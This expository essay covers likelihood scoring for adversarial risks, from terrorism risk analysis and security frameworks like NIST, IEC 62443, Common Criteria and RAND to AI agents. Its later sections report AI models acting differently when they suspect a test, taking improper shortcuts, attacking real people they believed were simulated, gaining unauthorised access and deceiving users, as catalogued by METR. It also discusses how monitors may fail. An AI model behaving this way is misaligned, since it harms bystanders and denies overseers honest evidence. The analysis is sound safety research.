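The failure rates behind a likelihood score can drift as equipment ages or staff change, and a heatwave can raise many of them at once, but none of these changes happens because somebody has read the estimate.

The dispute over whether such estimates work for opponents mostly concerns terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that engineers had developed to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. A common version is:

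risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs × consequence of success

Analysts also call this "threat × vulnerability × consequence". Ezell and colleagues defended it in 2010 and saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for attacks and for natural disasters or engineering failures. Brown and Cox argued that attacks are different because attackers choose what to do using their own information, which may include the defender's estimates.

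In the paper's simplest example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too difficult. The top two attacks now have a probability of zero because the experts ranked them highest. A different attacker might choose the attack ranked first, taking it to be the most likely to succeed. The experts would then always be right about which attack belongs first, but a randomly ordered list would be just as accurate about that.

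Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Both sides know these figures. The attacker wants only to succeed, so with no further information he chooses B, but he may be able to do some research first. Brown and Cox give the chances of each choice, and the last column follows from them.

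| What the attacker can find out first | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Chance of a successful A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Whether A would work and whether B would work | 30% | 42% | 30% |

In the second row, 40% of the time he learns from his research that B would fail, so he tries A instead. In the third, he tries A whenever it would work and B when only B would work. The remaining 28% of the time, he learns that neither would work and makes no attempt.

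The defender knows the same facts about A and B in every row. If he used the probability levels from MIL-STD-882E, he would rate a successful attack A Improbable in the first row and Frequent in the other two. An undefended attack in the example would kill a million people, so the risk from A would be Medium or High depending on what the attacker could look up. Brown and Cox show that the attacker's access to information can change what the defender should do. If the attacker can research B, protecting only against B would save an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the same budget between A and B would save an expected 576,000.

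Past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented the following record, in which some attackers are well trained and others are not.

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Poorly trained | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both groups, but A looks more dangerous in the bottom row because the skilled attackers mostly chose it. A defender who has only that row would conclude that he is four times as vulnerable to A. Accident statistics can hide the same kind of reversal. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have more deaths than its neighbour while treating every type of patient better. But unlike a patient's illness, an attacker's choice between A and B can change in response to safety measures. If the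 defender strengthens his defences against A and the skilled attackers move to B, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its parts. Suppose a warehouse door is unlocked one day in ten and a thief comes one day in ten. Multiplying the two gives a successful theft one day in 100. If the thief watches the door and comes only when it is unlocked, he succeeds one day in ten. The formula would still be correct if the analyst used the probability of success on the days when the thief comes, which is 100%, but to know that figure the analyst would have to know how the thief decides when to come.

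Brown and Cox describe Ezell's reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell argued that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real terrorism risks. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

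The examples refute the claim that attacks and earthquakes need the same treatment, but they don't show how large the errors are in practice or that the alternatives would do better. Brown and Cox don't reject probabilities altogether. They accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and say that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how people do it. Cox also recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

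The two sides also disagreed about how well forecasts perform. Ezell cited an early-warning system that was meant to forecast political crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system, which found that very simple models could come close to the target by relying heavily on what happened in the previous period. According to the evaluation, a model that relied only on past events would miss every new outbreak of conflict. A forecast of AI incidents could fail in the same way, because the first severe event of a new kind has no precedent to extrapolate from.

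An assessor who gives an opponent a likelihood score needs to state which defences were in place and what the opponent could find out about them. If the assessor doesn't know, it is more honest to give a range than a single letter, even if the range runs from Improbable to Frequent. An AI agent is in the attacker's position when it can learn how its overseers check its work, and its rate of misconduct may then change whenever they change the checks. The rate can fall as well as rise. Brown and Cox note that an attacker who learns that the defences are good may give up, a deterrent effect that has no place in the analysis of engineering failures.

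### Past incidents and tests as a sample

Studying minor incidents, such as the VA's close calls, helps prevent serious ones if both have the same causes, as with the two similar vials. Testers make a related assumption when they run a system many times and treat the results as a sample of its future behaviour.

Suppose a company runs an agent through 3,000 independent trials and sees no severe event. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be:

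0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The company can therefore put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Even when the limit holds, it is only modest reassurance, since an agent with a rate of 0.1% would cause about 1,000 severe events in a million tasks. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean trials.

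Shared causes can weaken the limit even without an opponent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 small variations on each of 30 scenarios, the results within a scenario may all depend on the same few conditions. In the extreme case, the company effectively has 30 trials and a limit of about 10%. Testers can fix this by writing more varied scenarios.

The problem is harder to fix if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials and always holds back in those. Only the other 300 trials measure its normal behaviour, and the company doesn't know which ones they are. The limit then rises to 1%. If the agent recognises every trial, a clean record is compatible with any rate in real use, up to 100%, and running more of the same trials won't help.

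In one AISI test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of episodes that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), its account of AISI's December research.

A model may mention that it could be in a test, reach no conclusion and then do what it would have done anyway, so it would be a mistake to put 96% into the calculation above and discard all but 120 of the 3,000 trials. The 96% figure shows that testers can't assume the model is unaware, but they need other evidence to know how much this matters.

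Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where a sense of being tested shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such cases in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the test results for it.

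*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure an effect, in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The task was designed to tempt the model into taking an improper shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A tester who always included the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate without it by a factor of about five.

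The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They cover one artificial task, chosen because changing it had been especially revealing in earlier work. Both versions of the task were tests, so neither measures the rate of cheating in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the traps in peralice's wider benchmark, but it did cheat on a programming task with exploitable flaws that nobody had built as a trap. The low figures on the benchmark may partly reflect how recognisable the traps were.

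A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

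A test record could thus overstate misconduct as well as understate it, since some models may do things when they think they are in a simulation that they would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure. Their results support this advice, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can hurt them.

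The uncertainty makes it hard to interpret an improvement. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic should lower its estimate of severe misconduct in real use if training is responsible, but it may have no reason to if awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more widespread than the company believes.

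Searching records of models' past behaviour doesn't require building a convincing test, but it brings back the problem of exposure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

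Four cases in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million, which seems far below Improbable, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. If, hypothetically, only 4,000 did, the rate would be one in 1,000. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged, so the reviewer might have shared blind spots with the models under review.

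Any search also misses some of what it looks for. AISI checked its monitor for cheating against examples that its staff had identified by hand, and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 60% of severe events at random, a clean record of 3,000 trials limits the true rate to about 0.17% instead of 0.1%. That correction works only while the catch rate stays at 60%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team expected. A catch rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

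## How security practice grades attackers and defences

Computer security defences often weaken over time because attackers keep learning, so specialists seldom have a steady failure rate to work from. One method instead grades attackers by their capability and intent. Another grades a defence by the strongest attacker it should withstand. Both usually treat the severity of the harm separately.

### Threat sources in NIST's guide

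In 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a widely used version of the first method, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1). The guide is built around the "threat source", which is whoever or whatever could start a harmful event. In one of its examples, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

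NIST sorts threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are people, groups, companies or states that try to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment or software that fails, for instance through age, and environmental sources include floods, fires and telecommunications outages. Assessors score adversarial sources separately on capability, intent and targeting. They score other sources only on "range of effects", which is how much of the organisation's computer resources the event would involve.

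Each score runs from 0 to 100 and has five levels. The descriptions of capability and intent, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Capability | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Very Low (0–4) | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | To disrupt or deface computer systems, with no concern about detection |
| Low (5–20) | Limited resources, expertise and opportunities | To obtain critical or sensitive information, or disrupt systems, with no concern about detection |
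| Moderate (21–79) | Enough for multiple successful attacks | To obtain or change specific information, or disrupt systems, from a foothold inside them, while limiting detection |
| High (80–95) | Sophisticated expertise and significant resources, enough for multiple coordinated attacks | To undermine critical parts of a core function, or get into a position to do so later, while taking great care to avoid detection |
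| Very High (96–100) | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, enough to create opportunities for continuous attacks | To severely impede or destroy a core function, with concern about exposure only where it would get in the way |

The intent scale measures an attacker's ambition and caution, not malice. A vandal who hates a company and wants to deface its website ranks Very Low, while a contractor who has no feelings about the company but is hired to destroy its main business ranks Very High. Evidence of concealment suggests a rank in the middle or upper part of the scale, but an attacker who makes no effort to hide could rank at either end.

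Targeting measures how specifically an attacker pursues one victim. Attackers at the lowest level may have no particular organisation in mind, while those at the highest level persistently study one organisation, down to individual employees and suppliers.

An assessor then works out the risk in five steps:

1. Estimate how likely the event is to start within a stated period, such as the next year. For an attack, the estimate typically depends on capability, intent and targeting. For an accident or a failure, it comes from historical records or other data.
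2. Estimate how likely the event is to do harm once it has started, given the weaknesses in the system and the defences in place.
3. Combine the two into an overall likelihood.
4. Score the impact, using the greatest harm to the assets involved.
5. Combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk.

NIST uses one worksheet for attacks and another for everything else. The attack worksheet has columns for capability, intent and targeting where the other has one for range of effects. Both have a separate column for impact, so an attacker's intent can raise the likelihood of an event but doesn't change the severity of the harm.

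NIST offers its scales as examples for organisations to adapt, but gives no formula for turning capability, intent and targeting into a likelihood. It recommends that assessors explain the values they choose so that other experts could reach the same result from the same data. If an attacker has High capability and Low intent, two careful assessors could still disagree about how likely an attack is.

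The 2012 guide also has no obvious place for an AI agent. Its adversarial sources are all people or organisations, and it groups software with structural sources such as worn-out disks and broken thermostats. Whether an agent's intent counted would therefore depend on which worksheet the assessor chose. If the assessor followed the list literally, the agent that deleted the $40,000 of records would get a score for its range of effects but none for intent. An assessor who treated it as an insider would score its capability, intent and targeting.

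### Attackers who fit more than one level

A security manager planning a budget may find three separate scores awkward. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, combined them into a single scale called Cyber Prep. *Improving Cyber Security and Mission Assurance via Cyber Preparedness (Cyber Prep) Levels* (Bodeau, Graubart and Greene, 2009) describes five levels of threat and matches each to a level of preparation.

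| Level | Threat | Typical actors | Typical intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vandalism | Hackers and small disaffected groups | To disrupt or embarrass the victim |
| 2 | Theft and crime | Individuals, loose groups, activists, insiders, industrial spies | To take information or disrupt business for profit or a cause |
| 3 | Incursion and surveillance | State bodies, organised criminals, sophisticated terrorist groups | To learn about systems, take or change specific information and prepare later attacks |
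| 4 | Sabotage and espionage | Professional intelligence or military operatives | To obtain high-value information or undermine critical parts of a mission |
| 5 | Conflict and warfare | Armed forces, very capable insurgents or terrorists | To severely undermine or destroy the victim's mission, information or infrastructure |

The levels are cumulative because a capable attacker will use a simple method if it works. An organisation that faces level 3 attackers therefore also has to prepare for the methods of levels 1 and 2. Bodeau and colleagues expected attackers to begin with simple methods and switch to more advanced ones when a defence stopped them, so a crude attack is weak evidence that the attacker is unskilled.

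A single ladder works best when capability and intent rise together, but they often don't. An intelligence service with the skills for sabotage may only want to read email. An angry amateur may want to destroy a company but not know how. Insiders are at level 2 on this ladder, although an insider with administrator rights could do damage that would take an outsider far more skill.

MITRE acknowledged the problem in later versions. *Cyber Prep 2.0* (Graubart and Bodeau, 2016) gave the example of an attack that is typical of a lower class but uses more advanced capabilities. A longer paper with the same title (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017) kept five classes as a starting point but described each attacker by its goals, scope, timeframe and capabilities. Goals and timeframe correspond to NIST's intent, and scope corresponds to targeting.

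One of the paper's examples shows why the separate descriptions are useful. A former employee wants to embarrass or stalk old colleagues and can still log in because nobody cancelled the account. Bodeau and Graubart put this attacker in their second class, "cyber incursion". But the attack covers only email and messaging, a narrow scope that they associate with the class below, vandalism. The attacker is also moderately concerned with hiding their methods, which is typical of the class above, "cyber breach". The overall class is a reasonable summary, but it is more useful for a defender to know that the account is still open.

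Bodeau and Graubart recommend that an organisation expecting several kinds of attacker prepare several such profiles instead of assuming the worst case throughout. Different attackers call for different defences. Cancelling old accounts promptly would stop the former employee but do little against a criminal group that writes its own malware.

### Grading a defence by the attack it should withstand

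A factory owner buying a control system can't know who will attack it, but can specify how strong an attack it should resist. Industrial engineers do this with the IEC 62443 series, the security standards that IEC 61508 refers them to. *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, on the engineering website PERA, gives the definitions of the series' security levels, and *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page from the control equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric, adds typical attackers.

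| Security level | What the system should withstand | Schneider Electric's typical source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | Someone with no attack skills who makes a mistake |
| 2 | Intentional violation by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation | A cybercriminal or lone hacker |
| 3 | Intentional violation by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation | A hacktivist or terrorist |
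| 4 | Intentional violation by sophisticated means, with extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation | A nation state |

Level 0 is for systems that need no particular protection. The boundary between accident and intent lies between levels 1 and 2. In *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), the ISA Security Compliance Institute, which created a certification programme for industrial products, recommends level 2 as the minimum because level 1 covers only casual or coincidental access and misuse. Above that boundary, motivation and resources rise together. As with Cyber Prep, this is a problem for grading a determined attacker with few resources, who matches level 4 in motivation but level 2 in resources.

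Engineers can give different parts of a plant different levels. Under IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series that sets requirements for whole systems, they divide the plant into zones and the connections between them, and assign each a target level after a risk assessment. They compare the target with the level available products can provide, and later with the level the finished system achieves. A zone that controls a chemical reactor might have a target of 3, while the canteen's till has a target of 1. If a component falls short, another safeguard can compensate.

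The target level is a decision about protection. It can be right even if no attacker of that strength ever appears, just as a sea wall can be the right height in a decade without storms. But choosing the level still depends on a judgement about who might attack.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators look for attacks that work and give each one an "attack potential", a score for the effort, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The 2017 edition of the accompanying *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* has a table of points for each factor.

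Suppose an evaluator is testing a device that stores logs and is supposed to make them impossible to alter. She finds a way to forge an entry. The attack takes an expert three weeks and requires specialised equipment, less than a day of access to the device, and design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
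| Time | More than two weeks, up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted information | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy access | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out the attack. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19) and "High" (20 to 24), and 25 or more is "Beyond High". This attack needs Moderate potential. If it is the easiest one that works, the device can resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential but not those with Moderate potential.

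The score can fall without any change to the device. Suppose the expert publishes a program that lets anyone carry out the attack in an afternoon on an ordinary laptop. Time, expertise, knowledge and equipment now score 0, easy access still scores 1, and the total drops from 18 to 1, so the device loses its rating. The original score of 18 also overstates the difficulty for an attacker who has the expertise and documents from the start, such as one of the manufacturer's engineers.

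The Common Criteria defines attack potential in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, but the table used to score it has no row for motivation. The evaluator assumes that somebody wants to break in and calculates how much ability they would need. This makes the result easier to check, because another evaluator can repeat the attack and time it but can't reproduce an attacker's motives.

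### RAND's levels for theft of AI models

AI companies have a grading system of this kind for the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the system in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The system's five "operational capacity" levels each describe an operation by the people, time and money behind it.

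| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing access or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
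| OC4, leading state operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each operational capacity (OC) level has a matching security level, so a company at security level 3 should be able to stop OC3 operations. The scale rates individual operations rather than countries, because the same state can run many OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 for a few of its highest priorities.

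OC3 includes both insiders and criminal syndicates. Insiders usually have far less money and expertise, but they don't need it because they already have access. Nevo and colleagues grouped the two because a company would have to invest a comparable amount to defend against either, while acknowledging that the specific measures only partly overlap. Background checks, for example, may help against a disgruntled researcher but won't keep out ten hackers abroad. A company can therefore use the level to estimate its security budget, but not to decide what to buy.

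RAND later applied the same levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, reproducing the 2024 definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A company might want level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for this knowledge. The team listed 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to this knowledge, and asked experts how feasible each was for attackers at each level of capacity. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts to turn the highest security level into detailed requirements for data centres.

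Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even amateurs at OC1 could feasibly use several of the methods, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and information from former employees. These methods work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so knowing the attacker's capacity is of little help. The OC levels become more informative once a company has dealt with the mistakes that anyone could exploit.

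RAND's scale has no score for intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed it to set out what it would take to protect an asset from an attacker of a given capacity. They leave each company to judge who is likely to attack it and whether the protection is worth the cost. RAND's levels describe people trying to steal a model, whereas METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tiers for AI agents.

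### Scoring the flaw alone

Security teams often have thousands of known software flaws to fix and need a quick way to rank them. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much exploiting it would harm a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

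Suppose a flaw in a database program lets any user who has logged in over the network delete everyone's records. The flaw is easy to exploit, needs no help from another person and exposes no secrets. Its base score under CVSS version 3.1 is 8.1, or "High". If only an administrator could exploit it, the score would be 6.5, or "Medium", because fewer people could use it.

A score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) doesn't depend on whether the person who triggers the flaw is a vandal, a spy or a clerk who does it by mistake. This is reasonable, since the software company that publishes the score can't know who will exploit the flaw at each of its customers. Version 4.0, released in 2023, has an optional "threat" metric that lowers the score if there are no known attacks and no public code for carrying one out. The metric can show that somebody has acted, but not what they wanted.

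An administrator who abuses legitimate access may not need to exploit a flaw. If the job includes permission to delete records, software that lets the administrator delete them has worked as designed, and there may be no vulnerability for CVSS to score. The same is true of an AI agent whose owner gave it that permission.

### One lost database, three causes

The differences are easier to see if the loss is the same and only the cause changes. Suppose a company loses $40,000 of work from a live database, with a recent backup limiting the damage. In one version, a disk fails. In another, a careless employee runs a clean-up command on the live database instead of a test copy. In a third, a skilled database administrator deletes the records to ruin a colleague's project, then edits the log to make the loss look like routine expiry.

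The table applies NIST's scales to each version. The scores are illustrative, and other assessors could defend different ones.

| Field | Disk failure | Careless employee | Skilled insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | Structural | Accidental | Adversarial |
| Capability | Not scored | Not scored | Moderate |
| Intent | Not scored | Not scored | Moderate |
| Targeting | Not scored | Not scored | High |
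| Range of effects | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Main evidence for likelihood | Disk failure records | Records of past errors | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Impact | Low | Low | Low |

The administrator's intent is Moderate because he wants to destroy specific information and tries to avoid detection. His intent would be High if the assessor learned that he was also preparing to disable the company's main product. His targeting is High because he knows exactly which records matter to his colleague, although NIST wrote that scale with reconnaissance in mind and an insider needs almost none.

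The company can probably estimate the likelihood of disk failures and careless errors from past rates, but it may have no record of sabotage, either because none has occurred or because the administrator deleted the evidence from the log.

Despite these differences, all three versions would probably get the same risk level. NIST says that risk is typically no higher than impact, so an event with Low impact normally has Low risk even if it is almost certain to happen. The MIL-STD-882E matrix has a similar ceiling for Negligible harm. The worksheet records the administrator's intent, but the final grade doesn't show it.

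An assessor can raise the grade in two ways under NIST's method. The assessor can score the $2 million that the company would have lost without the backup, since the administrator could have deleted the backup too. NIST also lets the assessor treat repeated losses as a single event, and fifty deletions at $40,000 each would total $2 million. Either way, as with the AI agent, intent affects the grade only through a forecast of harm.

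IEC 62443's levels cover only security violations, so they exclude the disk failure, which is a matter for ordinary reliability engineering. The careless employee would come under level 1. The administrator has the specialist skills of level 3 but uses the simple means of level 2. RAND would put a comparable insider at OC3 if he were stealing a model. CVSS has no flaw to score in any of the three versions, assuming both people had permission to delete the records.

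### When intent is uncertain

The intent score is the weakest entry in the table. If the company catches the administrator, it may find messages about the colleague or get a confession. Before the event, its only evidence of intent would have been his job title, his access and perhaps some gossip.

Organisations that prepare for outside attackers often have even less information. Bodeau and Graubart suggest that they start by asking why anyone would attack them. A firm that holds credit card numbers can expect thieves, and one that supplies software to power companies may attract a state that wants to reach those companies through it. This is a reasonable way to list suspects, but it infers the attacker's intent from what the defender has, so it tends to miss people with unusual or personal motives, such as the administrator with a grudge.

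Direct evidence of intent is better when it exists. MITRE's *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023) calls for improved early warning of cyber threats from foreign terrorists, and for US counterterrorism strategy to cover these threats. Such warnings depend on someone noticing signs of intent before the attack, which is easier with a group that recruits members and issues threats than with a lone employee who tells nobody.

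Intent can also change overnight. A loyal administrator may turn against his employer when he learns he is about to lose his job, while his skills and access stay the same. Skills usually take longer to acquire, so analysts often treat capability as the steadier of the two. Bodeau and Graubart point out that this is less true than it used to be, because a motivated attacker with some money can buy malware and details of unpublished flaws. They describe capabilities last in their framework for that reason.

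NIST calls the way attackers adapt to defences "threat shifting". Attackers might wait, choose a less protected target, put more resources into the attack or switch to another method. Scores can therefore go out of date, so NIST advises organisations to monitor attackers' capability, intent and targeting continuously, and treats every risk assessment as valid only for a limited time.

Where the evidence is thin, an assessor can at least show how much depends on a guess. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a later NIST report, include three-point estimates among their techniques. The assessor gives a low, a most likely and a high figure. Suppose the figures for sabotage by an administrator in the next year are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. In a simple triangular model, the average is:

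(0.1% + 1% + 20%) ÷ 3 ≈ 7%

If the assessor cuts the pessimistic guess to 5%, the average falls to about 2%, so most of the estimate comes from that guess. A single score of "Low" or "Moderate" would have hidden this.

The most common answer is to rely on capability instead. The Common Criteria and RAND do so openly, and NIST lets organisations disregard a type of attack if they know of nobody able to carry it out. Capability is a sensible basis because evaluators can test what an attack requires, and because a defence that stops a capable attacker works whatever the attacker wants. But it is a poor guide to whom to worry about. The most able administrator in a company is probably also one of its most trusted, yet a scale based on ability alone would rank that person as its greatest internal threat.

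Security engineers often avoid the question of intent by limiting what anyone can do. IEC 62443 includes the principle of "least privilege", under which people and programs get only the access they need for their work. A company could also require two people to approve a large deletion and keep its logs on a machine that database administrators can't alter. These rules apply equally to careless employees and saboteurs, and a company can introduce them without accusing anyone.

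They are probably the best available answers, but they can't remove the need for judgement. Somebody has to be able to repair the database, and that person can usually damage it too. The company then has to decide how much to trust them, with about as little evidence of intent as before.

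## Scales that grade what an AI agent did

An AI agent usually leaves a record of the commands it ran, the files it changed and the messages it wrote, so some organisations grade its behaviour. These conduct-based scales rank events by what the agent knowingly did, regardless of the damage. Raters still have to judge what the agent understood, but they don't have to work out its ultimate aims.

### METR's incident catalogue

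The clearest scale of this kind is in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR updates the catalogue as it finds new cases and scores each one on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The damage an incident caused doesn't affect either score.

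An agent can overreach without deceiving anyone. Suppose a user asks it to tidy a single folder, and it also gives itself access to the rest of the server but says so openly in its summary. An agent can also deceive the user without overreaching, for example by staying in the folder but inventing a record of checks it skipped. Because METR uses two axes, it doesn't have to decide which is worse.

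Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Security engineers grade defences in a similar way, by the attack they should withstand.

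Overseers can act on a grade like this. The $40,000 loss in the database example depended on the backup being an hour old, so overseers can't learn anything about the agent from it. If the company knows that routine monitoring would have caught the agent, it has a reason to start monitoring. But the standard of "routine monitoring" can change. If monitors become less able to catch agents, as the UK AI Security Institute expects, METR may have to move the same behaviour to a higher tier.

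After METR assigns the tiers, Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, places each incident within its tier. Its overreach score reflects how difficult a person would have found it to do what the agent did, and its deception score reflects how difficult the deception would have been to detect reliably. Suppose two agents enter a server that is off limits, one with a password from a shared file and the other through a previously unknown flaw in the login page. If both belong in the same tier, the agent that found the flaw gets the higher overreach score, although both ignored the same instruction. The score therefore mixes skill with willingness to disobey, though it makes sense for someone who wants to know what the agent might manage next time.

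Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, which is also the grader. Any leniency toward its own model should affect only the order of incidents within a tier.

The catalogue has 44 incidents so far. METR took 18 from its own evaluations of what models can do. It judged more than 100 solutions in those evaluations to be cheating, and kept the ones that looked most interesting in a quick, informal review. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. It included every incident described in enough detail, and believes that most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies that took part in METR's February and March 2026 assessment shared the remaining 2 anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

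Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models' abilities and behaviour. Thirteen of those involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. The other three come from a blog post by OpenAI. Anthropic may have published more detail than its competitors, so these counts can't be used to judge whose models behave worst.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent's conduct had elements of both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no agent that took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if somebody had applied it.

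Some incidents came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", roughly an AI that runs outside its overseers' control. METR thinks keeping one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities these agents have shown.

The absence of effective tampering offers limited reassurance, because somebody has to notice an incident before METR can list it, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be the least likely to appear. Harold Shipman's murders stayed out of the adverse-event records for much the same reason. METR acknowledges that it relies mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. It also warns that many public accounts contain too little information to grade or interpret easily. The named models are also older than Claude Mythos 5, so the finding may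 not hold for current models.

The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what agents have done than of how often they do it. It does show that agents deceive people during ordinary work and capability tests, without a tester trying to provoke the deception.

### How developers judge their own agents

Anthropic used similar criteria to judge four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises and sometimes tried to abandon the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. Anthropic explicitly presented these points as its assessment of severity, though none of them concerns the damage.

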